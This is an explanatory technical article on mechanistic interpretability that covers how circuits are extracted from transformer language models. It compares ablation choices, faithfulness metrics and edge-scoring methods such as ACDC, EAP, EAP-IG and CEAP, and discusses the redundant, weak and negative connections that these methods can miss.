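# Extracting sparse circuits from transformers and deciding what to do with weak connections

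## What a circuit is and why weak connections matter

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Circuits are studied in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Much of the recent work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer has a very large number of internal connections, and most carry some signal on any given input. To extract a circuit, researchers therefore have to decide which connections to keep and what to do about the rest.

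Most of the rest are weak, meaning their weight or measured effect is small but not zero. A single weak connection hardly ever matters, but several thousand together might.

### The transformer as a graph

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps at every position in the text. Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers then alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier positions to the current one. An MLP layer processes each position separately, using simple nonlinear units called neurons. Each head and each MLP layer reads the stream through a linear map and adds its output back to the stream. At the end, another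 linear map turns the stream into logits, one score for each possible next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the residual stream is just the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and does no processing of its own. So a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 directly, whatever the layers in between do. The heads within a layer also work independently, since each adds its own contribution to the sum.

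One can draw a transformer as a graph in which each component is a node, with an edge from every node to every later one. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the "factorized" view. A circuit is a subset of the graph's nodes and edges.

The graph is large even for a small model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that circuit researchers have studied more than any other, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in its graph. Each head has three separate inputs: a query and a key, which together determine which positions the head attends to, and a value, which determines what it copies. Every earlier node has an edge to each of these inputs, which gives 31,320 edges into heads. Another 1,014 edges run into MLPs, and 157 run into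 the logits.

Many of these edges skip at least one layer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes 75 circuits from five models, and such edges make up 62.2% of the circuit edges in Pythia-70m and 88.7% in Pythia-410m, two open research models. High percentages are unsurprising, because most of the possible edges in such a graph skip a layer. But they show that a circuit is not a chain in which each layer passes its result only to the next.

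### Heads, neurons and features

The largest nodes in common use are whole attention heads and whole MLP layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses nodes of this size to describe a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. An edge between two heads carries a long vector, so it has no single weight, and researchers have to measure its strength by experiment. Nodes this large also hide their internal structure. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small, for example, contains 3,072 neurons but counts as one node.

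In a finer graph, the nodes are individual neurons and channels, where a channel is one coordinate of the residual stream or of a head's internal vectors. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) defines an edge at this level as a nonzero entry in a weight matrix, so each edge has a weight. The smallest possible MLP circuit has two edges and three nodes: a neuron, a channel it reads, and a channel it writes. But in a dense model, one trained in the ordinary way, almost every entry is nonzero, so almost every possible edge exists.

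We can also skip the channels and connect neurons directly. Elhage and colleagues call the strength of such a connection a virtual weight. We calculate it by multiplying the output weights of the earlier component by the input weights of the later one. GPT-2 small has about 620 million virtual weights from MLP neurons to those in later layers.

Another drawback of neurons is that many respond to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that tends to correspond to one recognisable property of the input.

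A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. If a network represents three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a reading of any one feature also includes minus one half of each of the other two values, an error called interference. The network can tolerate interference if the features are rarely active together, because a nonlinear unit can suppress small, rare errors.

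There is good reason to expect this kind of crowding in a transformer. Elhage and colleagues point out that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so by layer 25, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

Crowding also helps explain why weak connections exist. A virtual weight is zero only if the direction one component writes is exactly perpendicular to the direction another reads, which almost never happens in a crowded space. Some small virtual weights are therefore interference weights, which do nothing useful for the model's behaviour, but others are part of the computation, and size alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

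To get at the features themselves, researchers train a second network on the activations of the first. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) gives its standard form. For an activation vector h with d entries, the autoencoder computes a much longer vector z and then tries to rebuild h from it:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

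Here σ is a nonlinear function, and training adjusts the weights W and biases b to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z). The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises having many active entries in z, and α sets the balance between the two. The entries of z are the learned features. If training goes well, only a few of them are active on any one token, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing.

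A transcoder is built much like an autoencoder, but it learns to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer's computation, whereas an autoencoder only represents a state in another form. A cross-layer transcoder reads at one layer and contributes to the outputs of several later ones. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders.

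The third kind of graph uses learned features as nodes. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), the nodes are autoencoder features and the edges are causal effects of one feature on another. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) follows the same approach and keeps the features and edges whose estimated effect exceeds a chosen threshold. The software package *circuit-tracer* builds its graphs from transcoder features, input tokens, output logits and error nodes, which represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

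These graphs are easier to read than graphs of neurons, but they describe the model through a second trained network. Gao and colleagues object that the resulting circuits may reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model's own mechanism.

### Switching parts off

Ablation is the standard way to test whether a node of any kind matters. Researchers replace the node's value with something uninformative and see how the output changes. The replacement has to be chosen carefully.

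The right continuation of the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's performance on prompts like this by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A researcher might suspect that a particular late head copies "Mary" to the end of the sentence.

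Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which is simple but arbitrary. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, so removing it can break the model for reasons unrelated to Mary. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy in practice. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) adds that zeros typically lie outside the range of activations that occur during training, unless the network was trained with whole layers dropped at random.

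Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which keeps only the information that is constant across those prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so the average still indicates that a name belongs in a given position but not which name. They did not average over the original prompts because each of those repeats a name. That average would have kept the information that a name was repeated, which is a clue to the answer.

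The remaining option is to run the model on a corrupted prompt and copy the head's output from that run. Hanna and colleagues corrupt such prompts by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. If inserting the head's output from the Sally prompt destroys the preference for "Mary", the head was carrying information that distinguishes the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends corrupted prompts in general because they let a researcher trace one specific difference.

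*The Hydra Effect* notes that averaging over many corrupted prompts is different from mean ablation. Mean ablation inserts the average activation, while averaging over prompts inserts a different activation for each prompt and averages the effects. Suppose a node outputs 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and a later unit responds only to the excess over 1. Inserting the mean, 1, produces no response. Inserting 0 and 2 in turn produces responses of 0 and 1, which average to 0.5.

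The objection to zero ablation is much weaker for learned features. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* defends setting features to zero because a feature is nonzero only when it pushes part of the activation away from its mean, which makes zero the feature's default value.

Ablation can also target one edge and leave the rest of a node's influence alone. Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt and change what each node v receives. Without intervention, v receives the sum of the outputs z_u of all earlier nodes u. With intervention it receives the sum of

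i_e z_u + (1 − i_e) z′_u

where z′_u is the output of u on the corrupted prompt, and i_e is 1 if the edge e from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. With every i_e at 1, this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt. With every i_e at 0, it is equivalent to the model on the corrupted one. A circuit sits somewhere between.

### Scoring a circuit

Where exactly it sits is the question of faithfulness: how well does the circuit reflect what the full model does? Let b be the full model's score on clean prompts, b′ its score on corrupted prompts, and m the score with everything outside the circuit ablated. Hanna and colleagues define normalised faithfulness as

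(m − b′) / (b − b′)

A value of 1 means the circuit scores the same as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every edge corrupted. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the same ratio but replaces b′ with the score of the empty circuit. The two baselines are the same when the ablation uses corrupted prompts.

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found scores 3.10, which is 0.46 less than the full model's 3.56. They report this as 87% of the model's performance, which is what the formula gives when b′ is zero. If the corrupted prompts had instead reversed the answer, so that b′ was −3.56, the same circuit score would give a faithfulness of 6.66/7.12, or about 94%. The circuit would be no better, but its faithfulness would be higher because the same 0.46 shortfall would be divided by 7.12 instead of 3.56.

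A higher faithfulness score is not always better. Wang and colleagues found heads that make the right answer less likely, and a circuit that leaves them out can score above 1 while describing the model less well. Miller and colleagues showed that faithfulness scores also depend on the type of ablation, sometimes heavily.

### The long tail

To illustrate the difficulty with weak connections, suppose a unit adds up 1,003 inputs. On a certain prompt, three of them have size 1.0 and the other thousand have size 0.01. A researcher who wants a readable circuit drops every input below 0.05, which leaves three.

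If all the inputs are positive, the true total is 13 and the circuit accounts for 3 of it, so cutting the weak inputs loses 10, or 77%. If the three strong inputs are positive but the weak ones have random signs, the weak ones mostly cancel. Their sum has a typical size of 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.3, so the three-edge circuit is a good summary of the unit.

Researchers commonly rank edges by absolute size, but the inputs have the same absolute sizes in both cases, so this ranking can't distinguish them. Testing edges one at a time doesn't help much either. In the first case, removing any one of the thousand weak inputs changes the total by less than 0.1%, so each looks dispensable, although together they supply most of the sum.

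*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) considers the share of the total absolute score that falls inside the circuit as a summary of the tail. Circuits with the same number of edges did much worse on some samples than on others, and the paper's analysis supports the explanation that the omitted edges weigh more relative to the included ones on the bad samples. A low share is therefore a reason to worry about a circuit, but it doesn't measure the damage, because the share is the same whether the weak inputs add up or cancel. In the invented example, it is 3/13, or 23%, in both cases.

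Whether a circuit passes a test can also depend on the value that replaces the edges it leaves out. In the earlier example, the weak inputs add up to 10. If each has the same value on every reference prompt, mean ablation restores the whole 10 and the three-edge circuit loses nothing, while zero ablation loses all of it. If the weak inputs sum to 10 on this prompt but to zero on average, mean ablation loses the 10 as well.

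When the signs agree, the researcher could recover 90% of the total by keeping 870 of the weak inputs along with the three strong ones, but a diagram with 873 edges feeding a single unit would be impractical to read.

Researchers have responded in two ways. Most start from a dense model, score its connections, cut the weak ones and check how much of the model's behaviour remains. For example, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that keep 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of the model's performance. This approach has the great advantage of working on models that already exist, but it loses some of the model's behaviour in exchange for a graph of manageable size.

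The alternative is to keep a tail of weak connections from forming. Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, with as few as about one in a thousand nonzero. An absent connection contributes nothing on any prompt or with any choice of signs, so no threshold is needed to decide whether it exists. They concede that these models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and they still had to prune each one to isolate the part that performs a given task.

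## Scoring each connection in an ordinary trained model

A researcher needs to score each connection, or edge, in a dense model before cutting the weak ones. The most direct method is to corrupt the edge and measure how much the output changes. That takes a separate run of the model for every edge, so most later methods estimate the change from gradients, which takes only a few runs for the whole graph.

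The methods require different amounts of compute, and they can also give the same edge very different scores. To compare them, suppose a unit receives two inputs, a and b, and outputs min(1, a + b). Both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Replacing both with their corrupted values lowers the output from 1 to 0, but replacing only one leaves it at 1.

### Patching one edge at a time

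The direct test is activation patching, the swap of an edge's clean value for its corrupted one that the previous section described. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the resulting score as

|L(x_clean | do(E = e_corr)) − L(x_clean)|

Here L is a measure of the model's output, such as the logit difference, and do(E = e_corr) means setting edge E to its corrupted value. Path patching is the same intervention on a longer route through the model. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Wang and colleagues used path patching to find their circuit in GPT-2 small.

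Patching every edge takes one forward pass per edge, which for GPT-2 small means 32,491 passes on every batch of prompts. Syed and colleagues found that this took too much compute and patched every edge only in a smaller model. Hanna and colleagues did patch every edge of GPT-2 small, mainly so they could check methods that use less compute against the results.

In the test case, corrupting a alone leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1 and the edge from a scores 0. The edge from b scores 0 for the same reason. Dropping every edge that scores 0 removes both, and the output falls to 0.

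### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with the full graph and goes through the nodes from the output back to the input. At each node it tests the incoming edges one at a time. It corrupts the edge, keeps all previously removed edges corrupted as well, and computes

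D_KL(G ‖ H_new) − D_KL(G ‖ H)

where G is the full model, H is the circuit before the test, and H_new is the circuit without the edge. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's. If the difference is less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge for good.

ACDC does better than single-edge patching on the test case because earlier removals stay in place during later tests. If it tests a first, the output stays at 1, so ACDC removes a. Removing b as well would change the output to 0, so ACDC keeps b. In the opposite order, it would remove b and keep a. Either circuit reproduces the output, but each contains only one of two equally good inputs, and which one depends only on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer that computes this function and found that ACDC kept just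 one input. The order also affected their results on a trained two-layer model.

ACDC worked well on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small should complete with a number above 17. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On two tiny transformers that run known programs, it did poorly when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts, but it recovered the exact circuits when they used zeros as the replacements.

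The threshold applies to each removal separately, so it doesn't limit the total damage. Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on a four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions (the docstring task) and has 1,377 edges. With τ = 0.005, ACDC removed 1,119 of them. If each removal had added nearly 0.005 to the divergence, the circuit's divergence would have been about 5.6. It was 0.33, so the small losses did not build up much in this case. But ACDC could still remove many weak edges whose effects have the same sign, one by one.

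The published algorithm tests each edge once, so the number of tests grows roughly as the square of the number of nodes. For GPT-2 small, that is about 32,000 tests, which have to run in sequence because each depends on the results of earlier ones. Syed and colleagues describe the number of forward passes as growing exponentially with the number of nodes, which seems too pessimistic.

### Edge attribution patching

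Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced, replaces all these runs with an estimate. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimated change in L is

(z′_u − z_u) · ∇_v L

where z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, and ∇_v L is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v on the clean prompt. The gradient gives the rate at which L changes as v's input starts to move. Multiplying it by the full difference in u's output assumes that L keeps changing at that rate all the way to the corrupted value.

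Three passes are enough to score every edge because all edges into the same input share one gradient. GPT-2 small has only 445 such inputs, counting three per head, and a single backward pass produces all their gradients. Two forward passes supply the clean and corrupted outputs.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had mapped by hand. EAP was better than ACDC at picking out the known edges on two tasks and worse on the third. This is encouraging, but Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are imperfect.

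EAP did well even though its estimates were poor. On the docstring task, EAP scores correlated weakly with activation patching scores (R² = 0.27), and Syed and colleagues concluded that EAP overstated effects by about a factor of two. When they gradually moved one badly scored edge from its clean value to its corrupted value, the logit difference changed quickly at first and then more slowly, so extrapolating from the initial rate, as EAP does, overstated the total change. Running ACDC on the edges EAP selected gave better results on this task than EAP alone.

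EAP can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose a unit outputs min(1, a), and a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the function is flat at a = 2, so the gradient and the EAP score are both 0. The same problem rules out KL divergence from the unpatched model as the measure L. Before any edge is patched, that divergence is at its minimum of 0, so its gradient is 0 and every edge would score 0.

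Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error for heads and neurons. If δ is the change in a component's value, the leading term that the gradient estimate leaves out is

½ δᵀHδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, which describes its curvature. Computing this term takes one additional backward pass. Adding it to the estimate corrects most of the error when δ is small, and dividing its absolute value by that of the original estimate gives a reliability score. A score near 1 is a warning that the error may be as large as the estimate.

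Zhang and Wang found that the curvature comes mostly from the rest of the network. The network's contribution was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Corrections based on the component alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and correct each one. Five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Several steps would also help with min(1, a), where both the slope and the curvature are zero at the starting point.

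None of this helps with min(1, a + b). The gradient at the clean point is 0, so EAP gives both edges a score of 0. This is exactly the effect of patching one edge at a time: if b stays at 1, the output remains at 1 however far a falls. A more accurate estimate would still be 0, because the problem is with single-edge patching itself.

### Averaging gradients along a path

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), the method that Hanna and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes gradients at several points between the two prompts. Text has no halfway point between "Mary" and "Sally", but the embeddings do. If x and x′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, the score is

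(z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∇_v L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

with k running from 1 to m. Each term requires a run on a different blend of the prompts, so the cost is roughly m times that of EAP. Hanna and colleagues found m = 5 sufficient. The blends also make KL divergence usable, since its gradient is no longer zero everywhere.

In the test case, suppose a and b rise together from 0 to 1 as the input moves from corrupted to clean. The output rises until both reach 0.5 and then stays at 1, so the gradient with respect to a is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The gradient averages 0.5 and a changes by 1, so the edge from a gets a score of 0.5 in absolute value, as does the edge from b. With m = 5, each edge scores 0.4 instead of 0.5, because only two of the five blends fall on the rising part.

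The improvement comes from changing the whole input at once. Patching corrupts a and leaves b clean, whereas the blended prompts partly corrupt both, so neither can fully compensate for the other.

Hanna and colleagues tested the methods on six tasks with GPT-2 small. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's overall, and sometimes much more so. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP did not give a high score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, which is essential for this task, but the other methods did. EAP's circuits of 100 or 200 edges were empty after Hanna and colleagues removed the nodes that had lost all their inputs or outputs.

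Activation patching was still better on the task about Mary and John. Its circuits soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at around 0.6 when the scores came from the logit difference. But EAP-IG with KL divergence did better than activation patching on the task of naming a word's category.

EAP-IG's scores correlated better with activation patching scores than EAP's did, at above 0.8 on every task. But its total estimation error was not consistently smaller, and its ranking agreed better with the patching ranking only among roughly the top 50 edges. These results are odd if EAP-IG is simply a more accurate version of EAP. Redundancy may be part of the explanation, since an estimate that exactly matched single-edge patching would also underrate redundant edges. Hanna and colleagues don't test this directly.

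### Conductance and the order of edges

EAP-IG is still the baseline for new ways of scoring edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it the state of the art and compares it with a new method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP). Researchers still use ACDC and EAP to represent simpler approaches, as Chen, Yang and colleagues do in their comparison in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025). Zhang and Wang list other recent alternatives, including RelP and EAP-GP, which change the attribution rule to make circuits more faithful.

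CEAP alters one detail of EAP-IG. Divide the path from the corrupted to the clean input into K equal steps, and let z_u^k be the output of node u after k steps. EAP-IG gives the gradient at every step the same weight, as if z_u moved at a constant speed. CEAP weights each gradient by the distance that z_u actually moves during the step:

Σ ∇_v M(x^k) · (z_u^(k+1) − z_u^k)

with k running from 0 to K − 1. M is the output measure and x^k is the input after k steps. As K grows, the sum approaches an integral known as the conductance. CEAP needs the same number of gradients as EAP-IG for a given K, although the paper's experiments used 200 steps for both methods on GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with Hanna and colleagues' five.

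The argument for CEAP depends on a property called additive order preservation. Suppose an output is a sum of branches, f_1(y_1) + f_2(y_2) + …, where each y depends on the input. Patching y_1 changes only f_1, so the output changes by the same amount as f_1. A scoring method preserves order if one branch gets a larger absolute score than another exactly when patching it changes the output more. The paper proves that conductance has this property and that integrated gradients do not.

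An example with two branches shows why. Let x go from 0 to 1. The first branch has y_1 = x and contributes y_1 to the output, a change of 1. The second has y_2 = x² and contributes 1.2 y_2², a change of 1.2. Conductance adds up the changes in each contribution along the path, so it gives exactly 1 and 1.2. Integrated gradients also give the first branch 1. For the second, the gradient is 2.4 y_2, or 2.4x², which averages 0.8 over the path, so the branch scores 0.8 and ranks below the first even though it contributes more. Integrated gradients underestimate the second branch because they weight all parts of the path equally, while y_2 changes fastest near the end, where the gradient is largest.

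A transformer's residual stream adds up the outputs of earlier layers, but later layers process that sum nonlinearly, which the theorem does not cover. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that the result is still informative because the first-order Taylor expansion of any function is a sum of branches. That is reasonable for small changes, but it fails for the case at issue here, min(1, a + b). At the clean point, the first-order expansion of this function is the constant 1, which does not depend on a or b.

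If a and b rise together, CEAP gives each edge a score of 0.5, the same as integrated gradients. If a instead rises from 0 to 1 during the first half of the path and b does so during the second half, the output reaches 1 before b begins to move. CEAP then gives a a score of 1 and b a score of 0, while integrated gradients still gives each 0.5. The clean and corrupted prompts are the same in both cases, and either input is still enough by itself to bring the output to 1.

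CEAP's better guarantee for sums therefore does not make it better at finding redundant edges. In the paper's experiments, CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, and its main practical advantage was selecting more consistent circuits across samples of prompts.

### When a low score means redundancy

An edge may score low because it does nothing or because another edge does the same job. Path-based scores make the second case easier to detect when only two edges share the job, but they help less as more edges share it. If a unit outputs the smaller of 1 and the sum of n inputs, and the inputs rise together, each edge scores 1/n. With a hundred inputs, each edge scores 0.01 and looks like a weak connection, although removing all of them would reduce the output to 0.

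Chen and colleagues call a unit like this an OR gate, as distinct from an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. They tell the three apart by patching in both directions. Noising, used in the methods above, puts a corrupted value into the clean run, while denoising puts a clean value into the corrupted run. The table gives the absolute change in output for one of two inputs, and the path-based score when both inputs rise together.

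| Unit | Noising one input | Denoising one input | EAP-IG or CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR: min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AND: max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ADDER: a + b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates. The path-based methods find the edges of both, but their scores can't show whether two inputs are interchangeable or both necessary.

Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in GPT-2 small on the task about Mary and John. They built one circuit by noising and another of about equal size by denoising. They classified edges found only by noising as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges. They then removed one or two edges into the same node and measured the change in KL divergence. Removing a single OR edge made little difference. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing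 two, while removing a second ADDER edge added considerably more damage.

The result for single OR edges is weak evidence, because those edges were labelled OR for having a small effect under noising. Better evidence comes from comparing the gates with the roles Wang and colleagues had already assigned to the heads. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads, which detect repeated text, fed the same S-inhibition head, which steers later heads away from the repeated name. AND gates usually combined heads with different roles. This is what one would expect if many OR edges are backups for each other.

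Chen and colleagues also tested completeness, whether a circuit includes all the important paths, by removing each circuit from the model and measuring how much performance dropped. In the min example, removing ACDC's one-edge circuit leaves the other input in place, so the output stays at 1, which shows that the circuit is missing an edge. On three tasks, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a circuit found by noising and denoising together reduced performance more than removing one of equal size found by noising alone. The gap was widest for EAP, which, by their analysis, can't detect any edge of an OR gate using noising alone.

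Combining the two directions roughly doubles the work. It made little difference to faithfulness with ACDC, since one edge from each OR gate is enough to reproduce the output. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the benefit hard to demonstrate. They also give no single figure for how common redundancy is, because the proportions of edge types depend on the method. ACDC produced nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EAP produced far fewer OR edges.

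Someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing its circuit has to remove the backup edges too. A researcher who only wants a small graph that reproduces the behaviour can leave them out, but shouldn't describe them as irrelevant.

### Edges with a negative effect

Some edges push against the model's answer. Corrupting such an edge raises the logit difference, so its score has the opposite sign from a helpful edge's. Whether the circuit includes it depends on how the researcher treats the sign.

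Suppose three edges add 3, 0.5 and −1.5 to the logit difference, so the full model's total is 2, and a researcher can keep only two edges. Keeping the two with the highest values gives 3.5, well above the full model's total. Keeping the two with the largest absolute values, 3 and −1.5, gives 1.5, which is worse on the task but closer to the full model.

The difference matters more when the model makes a mistake. On another prompt, the same edges might contribute 1, 0.2 and −1.5. The total is −0.3, so the model predicts the wrong answer. The circuit without the negative edge scores 1.2 and predicts the right answer, while the one that includes it scores −0.5 and reproduces the mistake. Discarding negative edges therefore makes the model look more capable than it is and removes part of the explanation for its errors.

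Hanna and colleagues select edges by absolute score for this reason. They are still wary of their best result on the word-category task, where EAP-IG with KL divergence produced a fully faithful circuit and the activation patching scores did not. They suggest that EAP-IG may have done so by missing important heads with a negative effect.

ACDC has a similar weakness. When Conmy and colleagues used it to preserve the logit difference, it failed to recover the known negative heads in GPT-2 small, because removing those heads improves the logit difference. KL divergence penalizes any departure from the full model's predictions, even one towards the right answer. With this measure ACDC did recover negative heads, but only at very small thresholds.

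Averaging over prompts can hide an edge even when the researcher selects edges by absolute score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* averages each edge's score over all prompts, then uses the absolute value of that average to select edges. An edge that adds 1 on half of the prompts and subtracts 1 on the other half therefore scores 0. Taking absolute values before averaging would keep this edge, but it would also raise the scores of edges whose effects are only noise.

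## Choosing how many scored connections to keep

Once every edge has a score, a researcher has to decide which edges to include in the circuit. The simplest rules keep the edges that score above a threshold, or a fixed number of the highest-scoring edges. But the highest-scoring edges don't always form paths from input to output, so other rules also consider how edges connect when selecting them. These rules can produce quite different circuits from the same scores.

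### The rules on a small graph

Suppose a model has three heads, A, B and C, each of which reads only from the input and writes only to the output. A positive score means the edge helps the model give the right answer.

| Head | Score of edge from input | Score of edge to output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | −1.5 | −3 |

In this example, corrupting either edge of a head has the same effect on the output, so exact patching would give both edges the same score. Gradient estimates for the two edges can differ, as they do here.

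A clean-up step usually follows, whatever the rule. Hanna and colleagues remove every node that has no inputs or no outputs left, together with its edges, and repeat until no such nodes remain. A head with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only corrupted values, so it behaves as it would outside the circuit, and one with no outgoing edges can't affect the output.

| Rule | Edges selected | Circuit after clean-up |
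|---|---|---|
| Absolute score of at least 2.5 | A to output, input to B, C to output | Empty |
| Top four by absolute score | The same three, and input to A | A |
| Top four by signed score | Both edges of A and of B | A and B |
| Greedy search for four edges | Both edges of A and of C | A and C |

The last row uses the greedy search from Hanna and colleagues, which starts from the output and repeatedly adds the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a node already in the circuit. Here it adds A's edge to the output, then C's, then the edge from the input to A, and then the edge from the input to C. The edge from the input to B has the second-highest score in the graph, but the search never reaches it because B's edge to the output scores only 1, so B never enters the circuit.

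Greedy search guarantees that every node has an output, but not necessarily an input. With a budget of three edges, it would have stopped before connecting C to the input, and the clean-up would have removed C. This also happens in real models. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the clean-up reduced EAP's 1,000-edge circuit to 807 edges, compared with 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence. Circuits built with the same edge budget can therefore differ in size by 20%. Even so, Hanna and colleagues found that greedy search gave more faithful circuits than taking the edges with the highest absolute scores.

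The meaning of a threshold also depends on the units of the score, which is a problem when comparing tasks. Hanna and colleagues measured a gap between GPT-2 small's clean and corrupted scores of 0.32 in probability on subject–verb agreement and 12.84 in logits on matching capitals to countries. A threshold of 0.05 is 16% of the first gap and 0.4% of the second. Keeping a fixed number of edges avoids this problem, but it assumes that every behaviour needs a circuit of the same size.

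### Testing the circuit during the search

Another option is to use a faithfulness test to decide when to stop. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a search that starts with the full graph and deletes any component whose removal leaves the circuit faithful by a chosen test. It goes through the components repeatedly until it can delete nothing more. Unlike ACDC, it limits the total damage from all deletions. The resulting circuit is minimal in the sense that removing any single component would make it fail the test, although a different order of deletion might have led to a smaller circuit.

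The same paper gives a much faster version that puts the components in a fixed order and uses binary search to find how many it can delete from the start of the list. This takes about 15 tests for the edges of GPT-2 small. The guarantee is weaker, because the search shows only that the circuit would fail if the next component in the list were also deleted.

*LAWFUL* (2026) instead builds circuits by adding components, and it returns several circuits rather than one. At each step it adds the component that most reduces the circuit's shortfall, until the circuit reaches a target of 30% of a baseline score. It then tries deleting components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest circuit that still reaches the target. It repeats this for targets of 40% to 90%, each time protecting the previous circuit's components from deletion, so every circuit contains the one before it. Comparing the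 circuits shows which components appear only at high targets. The method tests every remaining component before each addition, which would be very slow on a graph with tens of thousands of edges.

### Scoring a method at many circuit sizes

Someone comparing two scoring methods doesn't want the result to depend on where the cut falls. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), from Mueller and colleagues, therefore tests each method at ten sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. Plotting faithfulness f against the share of edges k gives a curve, which MIB summarises in two numbers:

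CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

Here C_k is the circuit with a fraction k of the edges, and both integrals run from 0 to 1. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and a method scores well by finding edges that help with the task. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. The best score is 0, and circuits score well by behaving like the full model, including where the full model does badly.

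The two measures can favour very different circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later competition that used MIB, in which EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.20 on the Mary and John task in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2. Averaged over circuit sizes, its circuits preferred the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. This is a good result if the goal is to find helpful edges, but the circuits describe the model poorly because they exaggerate its preference.

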